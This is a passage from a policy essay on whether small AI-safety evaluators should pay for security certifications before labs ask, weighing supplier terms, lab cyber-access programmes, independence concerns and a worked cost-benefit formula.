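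An organisation can also have a clean report and still break a company's terms. METR's three-day deadline for removing leavers' access would not meet OpenAI's terms for suppliers, which allow one business day. METR also has three days to apply critical patches, which is stricter than the 15 days allowed by OpenAI's 2026 terms. An evaluator could compare its planned controls with these public terms for free before paying for an audit.

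### Where evaluators differ from suppliers

The claim that labs treat evaluators this way is an inference. It seems reasonable for the basic steps, because a lab already has staff who send questionnaires and read SOC 2 reports, and it would be odd to create a separate process for a few evaluators. The RUSI taskforce's proposal for a security assessment before access is also consistent with this inference.

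But some of the supplier terms exist to protect customers. OpenAI's *Security Measures* says the company uses written contracts and security assessments for any subcontractor that receives business customers' data. Most evaluators never handle customer data, so a lab might be less strict with them than with the company that runs its customer support. Or it might be stricter, because evaluators may get a model without safeguards, which few suppliers do.

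Other terms would defeat the purpose of outside evaluation. Under OpenAI's 2026 terms, people on a project can't do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. METR studied the agents of four companies in one report. If each company had this clause, each could stop METR's researchers from studying the other three companies' agents at the same time.

Labs' rules on disclosing incidents are also a problem. Google's suppliers need its written permission for any statement about an incident that refers to Google, and OpenAI's subcontractors can't notify third parties about an incident involving its data or systems unless OpenAI tells them to or the law requires it. METR, Irregular and AISI published accounts of their failures in 2026 that other evaluators could learn from. Under terms like these, the three organisations might have needed a lab's permission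 to publish them. An evaluator that kept two labs' files on the same server might also have to ask one lab before warning the other that an attacker had got in.

A supplier's size can also affect what a lab requires. OpenAI's 2025 terms call for 24-hour video surveillance wherever a supplier stores or accesses its data, while the 2026 terms call for it only "where appropriate". Google defines "reasonable" safeguards partly by the size and complexity of the supplier's business. Its strictest rules, which include 24-hour guards and a room where phones are banned, apply only when at least 15 people work on Google's systems from the supplier's own premises. These rules would not apply to the twelve-person group.

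Labs have also offered early access without publicly stating any security requirements. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models, with applications due in January 2025. The announcement describes the research OpenAI wanted but mentions no security standard, certificate or questionnaire. OpenAI may have asked about security in the application form or afterwards.

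A lab will probably ask an evaluator to complete a questionnaire, provide some evidence, report incidents promptly and delete the data, and will welcome a SOC 2 Type 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate. It is much less clear whether the lab would insist on a certificate, or which of its other supplier terms it would drop.

### What help labs have given

A lab that wants more evaluators to pass its review can tell them what it requires, comment on their planned set-up, lend equipment, pay for the work, or accept another lab's review. Labs have done some of these things, but apparently not all.

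The easiest way for a lab to help evaluators is to tell them its requirements. In August 2026, Anthropic published the practices it had asked organisations that run hacking tests on its models to commit to. No lab seems to have published a similar list for ordinary matters such as laptops, accounts and transcripts, though one would not be hard to write. Google (2016) published the questionnaire it used for hundreds of vendors a year, and reported that vendors had used its tips to improve their security. Some also wanted to use the questionnaire on their own suppliers.

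A lab's comments on a planned set-up would be more useful to a small group than general requirements, which leave many practical questions open. The twelve-person group could send a lab a one-page diagram and ask whether it may keep transcripts in its rented cloud storage. If the lab objected, the group would find out before spending two months on the wrong design. There is no public case of a lab doing this for an evaluator, though labs may give such advice privately. The review of outside testing that OpenAI announced in August might lead to something similar.

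The best-documented kind of help is lending equipment or a workplace, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both done for evaluators on their premises. The evaluators then don't have to build an equally secure environment themselves, but this does little for their other work. For example, a METR researcher with an Anthropic laptop still needs a safe way to test another company's model.

We found no public case of a lab paying for an evaluator's audit, certificate, penetration test or security staff. The Future of Life Institute listed the support that seven AI companies gave outside safety researchers as of July 2025, and none of it was for security. The support consisted of mentoring, research grants, and programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI that typically gave researchers up to about $1,000 in credits for using models.

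Suppliers normally pay for their own compliance. Microsoft expects them to pay for the independent assessment, and Google expects them to fix vulnerabilities at their own cost. An ordinary supplier can recover the money by raising its prices, but METR doesn't charge labs, so it must find the money elsewhere.

There is also no public case of one AI lab accepting another's review of an evaluator. Technology companies have come closer to accepting each other's reviews of suppliers. Google makes its suppliers check themselves every year against the Minimum Viable Secure Product, a public list of basic safeguards that it developed with other technology companies. A supplier that has met the list for one company has already done much of what the next would require.

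Accepting another lab's review could save evaluators considerable time. Suppose, as a guess, that a full review takes the twelve-person group 40 hours, and a lab that accepts another's review needs only 15 hours of extra answers. Four separate reviews would take 160 hours, but one full review and three short ones would take 85. The labs would first have to agree on the questions. The second lab would also have to trust the first lab's judgement, which might be a mistake if the first lab had been careless with its own evaluators.

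### Governments and donors that have helped

Governments have paid for this sort of help when small organisations held something the government wanted to protect. The US National Security Agency (NSA) offers free services to companies that have defence contracts or hold non-public defence information. It blocks their computers from connecting to known malicious websites, scans their internet-facing systems for weaknesses and shares intelligence about attackers. It has also offered automated penetration tests. These services can help a contractor meet some of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171, but the contractor still has to do most of the work and pay for any assessment.

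Like the Defense Department, labs have secrets on the computers of small organisations that can't afford large security teams, and they would suffer much of the damage if those secrets were stolen. But the government has an extra reason to help these organisations, because it needs thousands of small suppliers to build its equipment, whereas a lab can release a model without any particular evaluator.

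The British government launched a funded Cyber Essentials programme in 2023, at first for small charities that handle personal data and small law firms that do legal aid work. Organisations that qualified got around 20 hours of free help from a specialist, who worked with them on the five controls and prepared them for certification. This is a good model for helping organisations with the less expensive security work. Twenty hours would be enough to encrypt twelve laptops and turn on a second login step everywhere, but not to prepare for a SOC 2 Type 2 examination.

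AISI got more serious help from the National Cyber Security Centre after the July incidents. But AISI is part of the government, so a private evaluator might not get the same help.

Donors have also paid for security. In 2023 Google's charitable arm pledged more than $20 million to university clinics in the United States, where students help hospitals, schools, charities and other small organisations protect themselves for free. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, has also supported such clinics. Through the Google grant, the parent company of a major lab paid for small organisations' security without choosing which ones the clinics would help. Students would be a poor defence against a foreign intelligence service, but they could help the twelve-person group write its policies and fill in a questionnaire.

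Many AI safety organisations depend on grants, and donors can budget for security. There appears to be no public grant specifically for certifying an AI evaluator, but an ordinary operating grant could cover the cost, and a funder could ask about security when awarding it.

### What a lab gains and risks by helping

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The computing credit OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about as much as eight SOC 2 audits at $50,000 each. Computing credit costs a lab less than its face value, and an audit requires the evaluator's staff time as well as the fee, but a large lab could easily afford to cover both the fee and the staff time.

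A lab has good reasons to help. If an evaluator leaks an unreleased model's abilities or lets an agent escape onto the internet, news reports will name the lab too. Labs have also promised more outside scrutiny than the existing evaluators can easily provide. If a lab wants six organisations to study a model and only two are secure enough, it will have to delay, break its promise, or help the other four improve. Helping can also save the lab time, because a group that understands the requirements will give better answers.

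The reasons against helping are mostly about responsibility. If a lab approves the twelve-person group's set-up and somebody then steals the transcripts, the group can cite the approval in its defence, so a lawyer would prefer that the lab set a requirement and leave the group to meet it. Detailed advice also takes time from security engineers, whom labs needed badly in 2026 to contain their own models. A lab that helps one small group will also have to explain to the next thirty why it won't help them.

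Accepting another lab's review also carries a legal risk, since competitors that jointly decide which evaluators are acceptable might face questions under competition law, especially if they reject their harshest critic. It would be safer for an independent body to do the reviews and let each lab make its own decision.

Some labs may also not want more evaluators, and publishing a list with an offer of help would make it harder for them to turn a group away. Outsiders cannot tell how much this matters, but it is a reason not to expect labs to help just because helping would take few resources.

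Labs seem likely to keep lending equipment to the few evaluators they want to admit, and to publish more requirements in areas where they have had accidents. They have less reason to pay for outside groups' certificates, especially when a group wants a model for its own research, because the lab then gets no evaluation in return.

### Whether help makes an evaluator less independent

An evaluator that depends on a lab's money or goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. If OpenAI paid for the twelve-person group's audit every year, the group would know, even without a threat, that writing a harsh report could make it lose the certificate it needed to work with all the other labs. OpenAI could also help friendly evaluators meet the security requirements and refuse to help others, which would let it choose its own evaluators while appearing to apply a neutral rule.

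Evaluators already depend on labs for access, which matters far more than a $50,000 audit. A lab that wanted to punish METR could end its access tomorrow. But this isn't a good reason to add another dependency. A small group with an annual budget of $1 million would notice the loss of $50,000 much more than METR would.

Some kinds of help make an evaluator much more dependent on a lab than others. A public list of requirements creates almost no dependence, because the lab's critics can read it as easily as its supporters. Comments on an evaluator's set-up create a little more, and they might show the lab how the evaluator plans to run its tests. Yearly payments from a single lab create the most, because the lab can stop them at any time.

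Under OpenAI's supplier terms, its staff could visit an evaluator's office and examine the evaluator's records, where they might find another lab's confidential files or a draft report criticising OpenAI. The terms also let OpenAI send a designated auditor, so an evaluator could ask for a contract under which an outside firm always does the inspection and tells the lab only whether the evaluator complies and what it must fix.

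Pooled funding would solve much of the cost problem. Several labs would pay into a fund, and an independent board would use it to pay for audits and penetration tests for any evaluator that met its published rules. Thirty evaluators at $50,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or $300,000 for each of five labs. A partial precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created with several philanthropists in 2023, with more than $10 million for independent research. It was not set up to pay for evaluators' security, but it showed that competing labs can contribute to a shared fund.

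Labs that disliked the evaluators a voluntary fund supported could still put pressure on it by stopping their contributions. Commitments of several years would reduce this risk, and a compulsory fee would reduce it further. American public companies, for example, must pay a yearly fee, roughly in proportion to their market value, to help fund the board that oversees their auditors, and they can't withhold the fee if they dislike the board's decisions.

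Evaluators can avoid taking payments from labs by relying on philanthropic grants, though donors can have their own interests. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. An evaluator that accepts help from a lab or a donor should therefore publish who paid, how much and for what, so that readers of its reports can judge for themselves.

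## Whether to get certified before a lab asks

Labs have little reason to pay for most outside groups' audits, so a group has to decide whether to pay for one itself before any lab asks. A SOC 2 Type 2 report takes roughly 8 to 12 months, so the twelve-person group could lose most of a year's access by waiting for a request. But if it starts earlier, it could pay for a report that no lab ever wants to read.

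The argument for starting early assumes that weak security would otherwise keep the group from getting access, and that the lab will grant access once the group meets its standard. It also assumes that the group can predict which standard the lab will require, and that meeting it takes months, so an early start saves time.

### What lab employees told Nardo

After a commenter asked about SOC 2, Cleo Nardo, who wrote *Model access for third-parties*, described talking to senior lab employees about how to keep outsiders' access close to insiders'. The employees thought the best way was for outside organisations to remove likely obstacles in advance, which would probably mean improving their security. Nardo doesn't say how many employees there were or which labs they worked for. The employees presumably know something about how their companies decide, but their preferred option also leaves most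 of the work and cost to the outsiders.

Nardo is doubtful about getting certified before a lab asks. Labs aren't loudly asking for better security, and it is unclear which kinds they care about. Good practice may also look different in six months, because AI is improving both attack and defence. Nardo would make any easy improvements now and deal with other obstacles as they come up. Nardo's July 2026 overview page, *Third-party model access*, gives lab incentives, outsiders' funding and government regulation as examples of possible obstacles, and doesn't mention security.

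This is one informed person's opinion, but Nardo also gives an example of guessing wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected partners. Nardo would have guessed beforehand that security would be the biggest obstacle to access, but Anthropic chose its partners on other grounds.

### What has kept organisations out

Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Besides its launch partners, Anthropic admitted over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. A successful attack on any of these partners' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Nardo concludes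 that Geodesic, a small AI safety group, would not have got the model even with the best security in the world.

But Anthropic also required each new partner to meet its security requirements before getting access, so security was a condition for organisations it had already chosen for other reasons. Under these criteria, the twelve-person group would not have been a candidate, however good its security was. It might become one, because Anthropic named "safety testers" among the organisations it wants to add. The security check could then delay the group's access.

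Governments can also block access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to RUSI, Anthropic suspended access for every customer, however good their security, to avoid compliance problems.

An executive order ten days earlier had set up a voluntary arrangement in which the US government previews certain models before any other trusted partner. The threshold for coverage is classified, so an outside group can't know whether the model it wants is covered. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought outsiders might now need government approval to get any non-public model from a leading lab.

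Such obstacles can arise and disappear quickly. By October, Anthropic was offering Mythos models to vetted security professionals. But the commenter who asked about SOC 2 had also asked whether renting a data centre in Europe was riskier than renting one in the United States. After June, that may be the more important question, because a certificate doesn't change a group's location or its staff's nationalities.

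### Whether a group can predict the standard

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give vetted people models with fewer refusals for cybersecurity work. The programmes are useful evidence because the labs publish many of the criteria. They aren't designed for AI evaluators, and a group that studies whether a model conceals its reasoning probably wouldn't qualify. But some safety researchers might benefit. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that cyber safeguards had been a huge problem for their group's work on controlling AI.

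Anthropic's earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, was for people whose legitimate work the company's safeguards were blocking, and the form's introduction mentions no certificate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers with different security requirements. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a product range called Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced its two tiers, Blue and Red, in August.

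The next table gives the criteria for Glasswing in June 2026 and for the other programmes around the start of December.

| Programme | Who can get access | Required security | Role of SOC 2 or ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organisations Anthropic selects, mainly because an attack on their code could be catastrophic | Anthropic's own requirements, which its announcement doesn't list | Not stated |
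| Cyber Verification Program: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | A second login step; keys replaced at least every seven days | None |
| Cyber Verification Program: Red Team Access | Penetration testing firms and organisations' own attack-testing teams | Phishing-resistant login; keys replaced at least every seven days; company accounts; devices the organisation controls; limits on outgoing connections; background checks | One of several accepted proofs for an organisation's own team |
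| Cyber Verification Program: Specialized Access | Teams authorised to test systems such as power grids, after a review involving the US government | The same, plus a single company login and managed devices with malware protection | Not stated |
| Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Adults with a paid plan who pass an identity check | A physical security key and stricter account settings | None |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | A single company login; for the model GPT-6 Cyber, also a list of permitted network addresses by default | Not stated |

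Only one row includes a SOC 2 Type 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must prove that the company has a security programme. It can use either document, but it can also use the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report or a paid bug bounty (rewards for people who report flaws) that has run for at least a year.

A penetration testing firm doesn't need any of these. It can show that it was recently credited with finding a publicly listed flaw, or that it holds a testing accreditation. A smaller firm can use other evidence, including at least two testers with professional qualifications and a redacted report of recent work. Anthropic mainly wants proof that such firms are competent and genuine, and accepts their own statement about their security. An AI evaluator is more like a testing firm than a company's internal team, so Anthropic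 might ask it for the same kind of proof.

OpenAI's published criteria are less specific. *Request Daybreak Access* lists two requirements for joining: an accurate and complete application and a willingness to provide more information. But the terms that participants accept let OpenAI ask for further documents or assurances, so it could require a SOC 2 report from a particular applicant without changing its public criteria.

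A group can therefore predict some of the basic safeguards quite well. Both labs want phishing-resistant logins for at least some kinds of access, and both want control over where people use their models. It is much harder to predict whether a lab will want a certificate and, if so, which one. OpenAI's and Google's supplier terms mention SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but the practices Anthropic asked of evaluators in August include no certificate.

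### How much time an early start saves

A group that waits for a lab to ask probably won't have time to get a SOC 2 Type 2 report or ISO 27001 certification. Anthropic announced 150 new Glasswing partners about two months after the first ones. A group that began work on a Type 2 report when it heard about Mythos in April would still have been writing policies at the time of the second announcement. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program page, updated on 6 October, gives Defense Access users until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived keys. Ten weeks is enough time to buy security keys and change some software, but not to complete a six-month test period.

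Starting certification early saves much less time if the lab only asks applicants to declare their safeguards. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. An audit also wouldn't delay access if the lab let the group start work before the audit was finished.

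### Whether passing brings access

The assumption that good security leads to access is the weakest of the four. OpenAI warns individuals that completing its security setup and identity check doesn't guarantee approval. It also considers the applicant's intended use, the risks, and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee access either.

Anthropic likewise doesn't promise to approve applicants who have the right evidence. Under an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, the lab may refuse an organisation whose work falls outside the programme or that mainly serves military or intelligence customers. Anthropic also considers whether somebody could legally compel the organisation to hand over its access. The twelve-person group could have an excellent audit report and still be refused on any of these grounds.

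The group might also turn down an offer of access. Under OpenAI's terms for its cyber programme, a participating organisation must pay for losses to third parties if anyone uses its approved accounts or keys in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. Government bodies that can't legally accept this are exempt. A small nonprofit might decide that it can't take this risk, even if an auditor has approved its security.

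The four assumptions are more plausible when a lab already wants to work with the evaluator. By that point the lab has accepted the purpose of the work and knows who the people are, so security may be one of the few questions left. If no lab has shown interest in a group, a certificate addresses a problem that may never come up.

### A worked decision

Suppose the twelve-person group is considering a certificate that costs *C*, including staff time. The probability that a lab will ask for this certificate is *p*, and the probability that the lab will grant access once the group has passed is *q*. Starting now would bring any access forward by *m* months, and each month of access is worth *V* to the group.

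If the lab asks, the group would have had to pay *C* anyway, so starting early costs nothing extra and gains *q* · *m* · *V* on average. If the lab never asks, the group has wasted *C*. Early certification pays if

*p* · *q* · *m* · *V* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

With invented values of *C* = $100,000, *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and *m* = 6, the left side is 0.6 × *V* and the right side is $80,000, so a month of access must be worth more than about $133,000.

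The result depends heavily on *p*:

| Chance that a lab asks for this certificate | What a month of access must be worth |
|---|---|
| 5% | $633,000 |
| 10% | $300,000 |
| 20% | $133,000 |
| 40% | $50,000 |
| 80% | $8,300 |

A group that gets ISO 27001 gains nothing in this calculation if the lab asks for SOC 2, so *p* is lower than the chance that a lab will want some kind of certificate.

The group can estimate *V* from its own budget. Suppose its twelve people cost $150,000 a month in total. If they can't do their main project without the model, a month of access might be worth close to $150,000, just enough to justify certification in the basic example. If they only want the model to speed up other research, its value depends on how far public models lag behind it.

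Nardo quotes rough numbers on this from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. In that forecast, the best internal model in June 2028 will make software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, while a model three months behind will make it about twice as fast. Access would make the group 1.4 times as productive as it would be with the older model, which is worth about $60,000 a month given its payroll. At that value, early certification pays off only if *p* is above 36%.

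In the same projection, by February 2029 lab employees work 84 times as fast and people with a three-month lag only 9 times as fast. A month of access would then be worth more than $1.2 million to the group, so even a 3% chance that a lab will ask would justify the cost of certification. Nardo expects the figures to overstate the gap for outsiders, because much of their work benefits less from AI than software research does. The figures are also speculative, and the events of June 2026 showed how suddenly a government can change who gets access. But if the group thinks they are even roughly right, it should reconsider certification about a year before it expects the gap to become large.

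Renewal costs count against starting early. Suppose that before any lab asks for its report, the group has to pay another $40,000 to keep it current. It pays this whether or not a lab eventually asks, so the right side of the formula rises from $80,000 to $120,000, and a month of access must be worth $200,000.

Certification could also reduce expected losses from theft, which favours getting it early. If the group had a 10% chance of a theft like METR's, which cost about $600,000, and certification halved that chance, the expected saving would be $30,000. A month's access would then need to be worth $150,000, rather than $200,000, to justify certifying early. Halving the risk is a generous assumption, since an audit would probably not have prevented METR's theft. The group could also get much of this benefit by improving its security without paying an auditor.

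### Full certification, cheap measures or waiting

The formula compares certifying now with doing nothing until a lab asks. The group could instead take cheaper measures that nearly every standard and programme includes, such as encrypting laptops, issuing physical security keys, closing former staff's accounts promptly, and writing a short incident plan. It could also replace its API keys every week and block unnecessary outgoing connections from machines that run models, as Anthropic requires for Red Team Access.

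Suppose these measures cost the group $10,000 and save two of the six months if a lab later asks for the full certificate. The next table shows the average gain or loss compared with waiting, with *p* still at 20% and *q* still at 50%. It leaves out renewals and the direct benefit of better security.

| Value of a month's access | Full certification now | Cheap measures now |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | −$44,000 | +$4,000 |
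| $130,000 | −$2,000 | +$18,000 |
| $200,000 | +$40,000 | +$32,000 |

Full certification is better than the cheap measures only if a month of access is worth more than $180,000, whereas it is better than waiting once a month is worth more than $133,000. Including renewals would raise the $180,000 threshold. The cheap measures also help if the lab never asks for a certificate but does ask about laptops and logins, which most security reviews cover.

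The group should keep dated records of what it does, such as who had access each quarter and when it closed each leaver's accounts. If it later needs a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor will want these records. It could also write down which servers hold a lab's material, so it doesn't have to work out the scope of an audit in a hurry.

Before paying for anything larger, the group should ask the labs it hopes to work with whether they will require the certificate. If access is worth $60,000 a month, a reliable answer would be worth up to $36,000 compared with waiting, because the group could start certification at once if the answer was yes and spend nothing if it was no. Labs may not answer, or may not know yet. Nardo suggests the group could also find out by requesting something non-public now, such as a model's hidden reasoning or the ability to fine-tune it, to see what obstacles come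 up.

Waiting to get certified makes sense for a group that works only with public models and doesn't plan to ask for anything else in the next year. It should still encrypt its laptops and use security keys for its own protection.

Full certification makes more sense for an evaluator that works with several labs. If each of four labs had an independent 20% chance of asking for the same SOC 2 report, the chance that at least one would ask is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A month of access would then need to be worth only about $31,000 for full certification to beat the cheap measures. Labs may copy each other's requirements, so the chance could be lower, but if all four did ask, one report would serve them all. Such an evaluator also holds several labs' secrets at once, so it has good reason to let an outsider test its security even if no lab asks.
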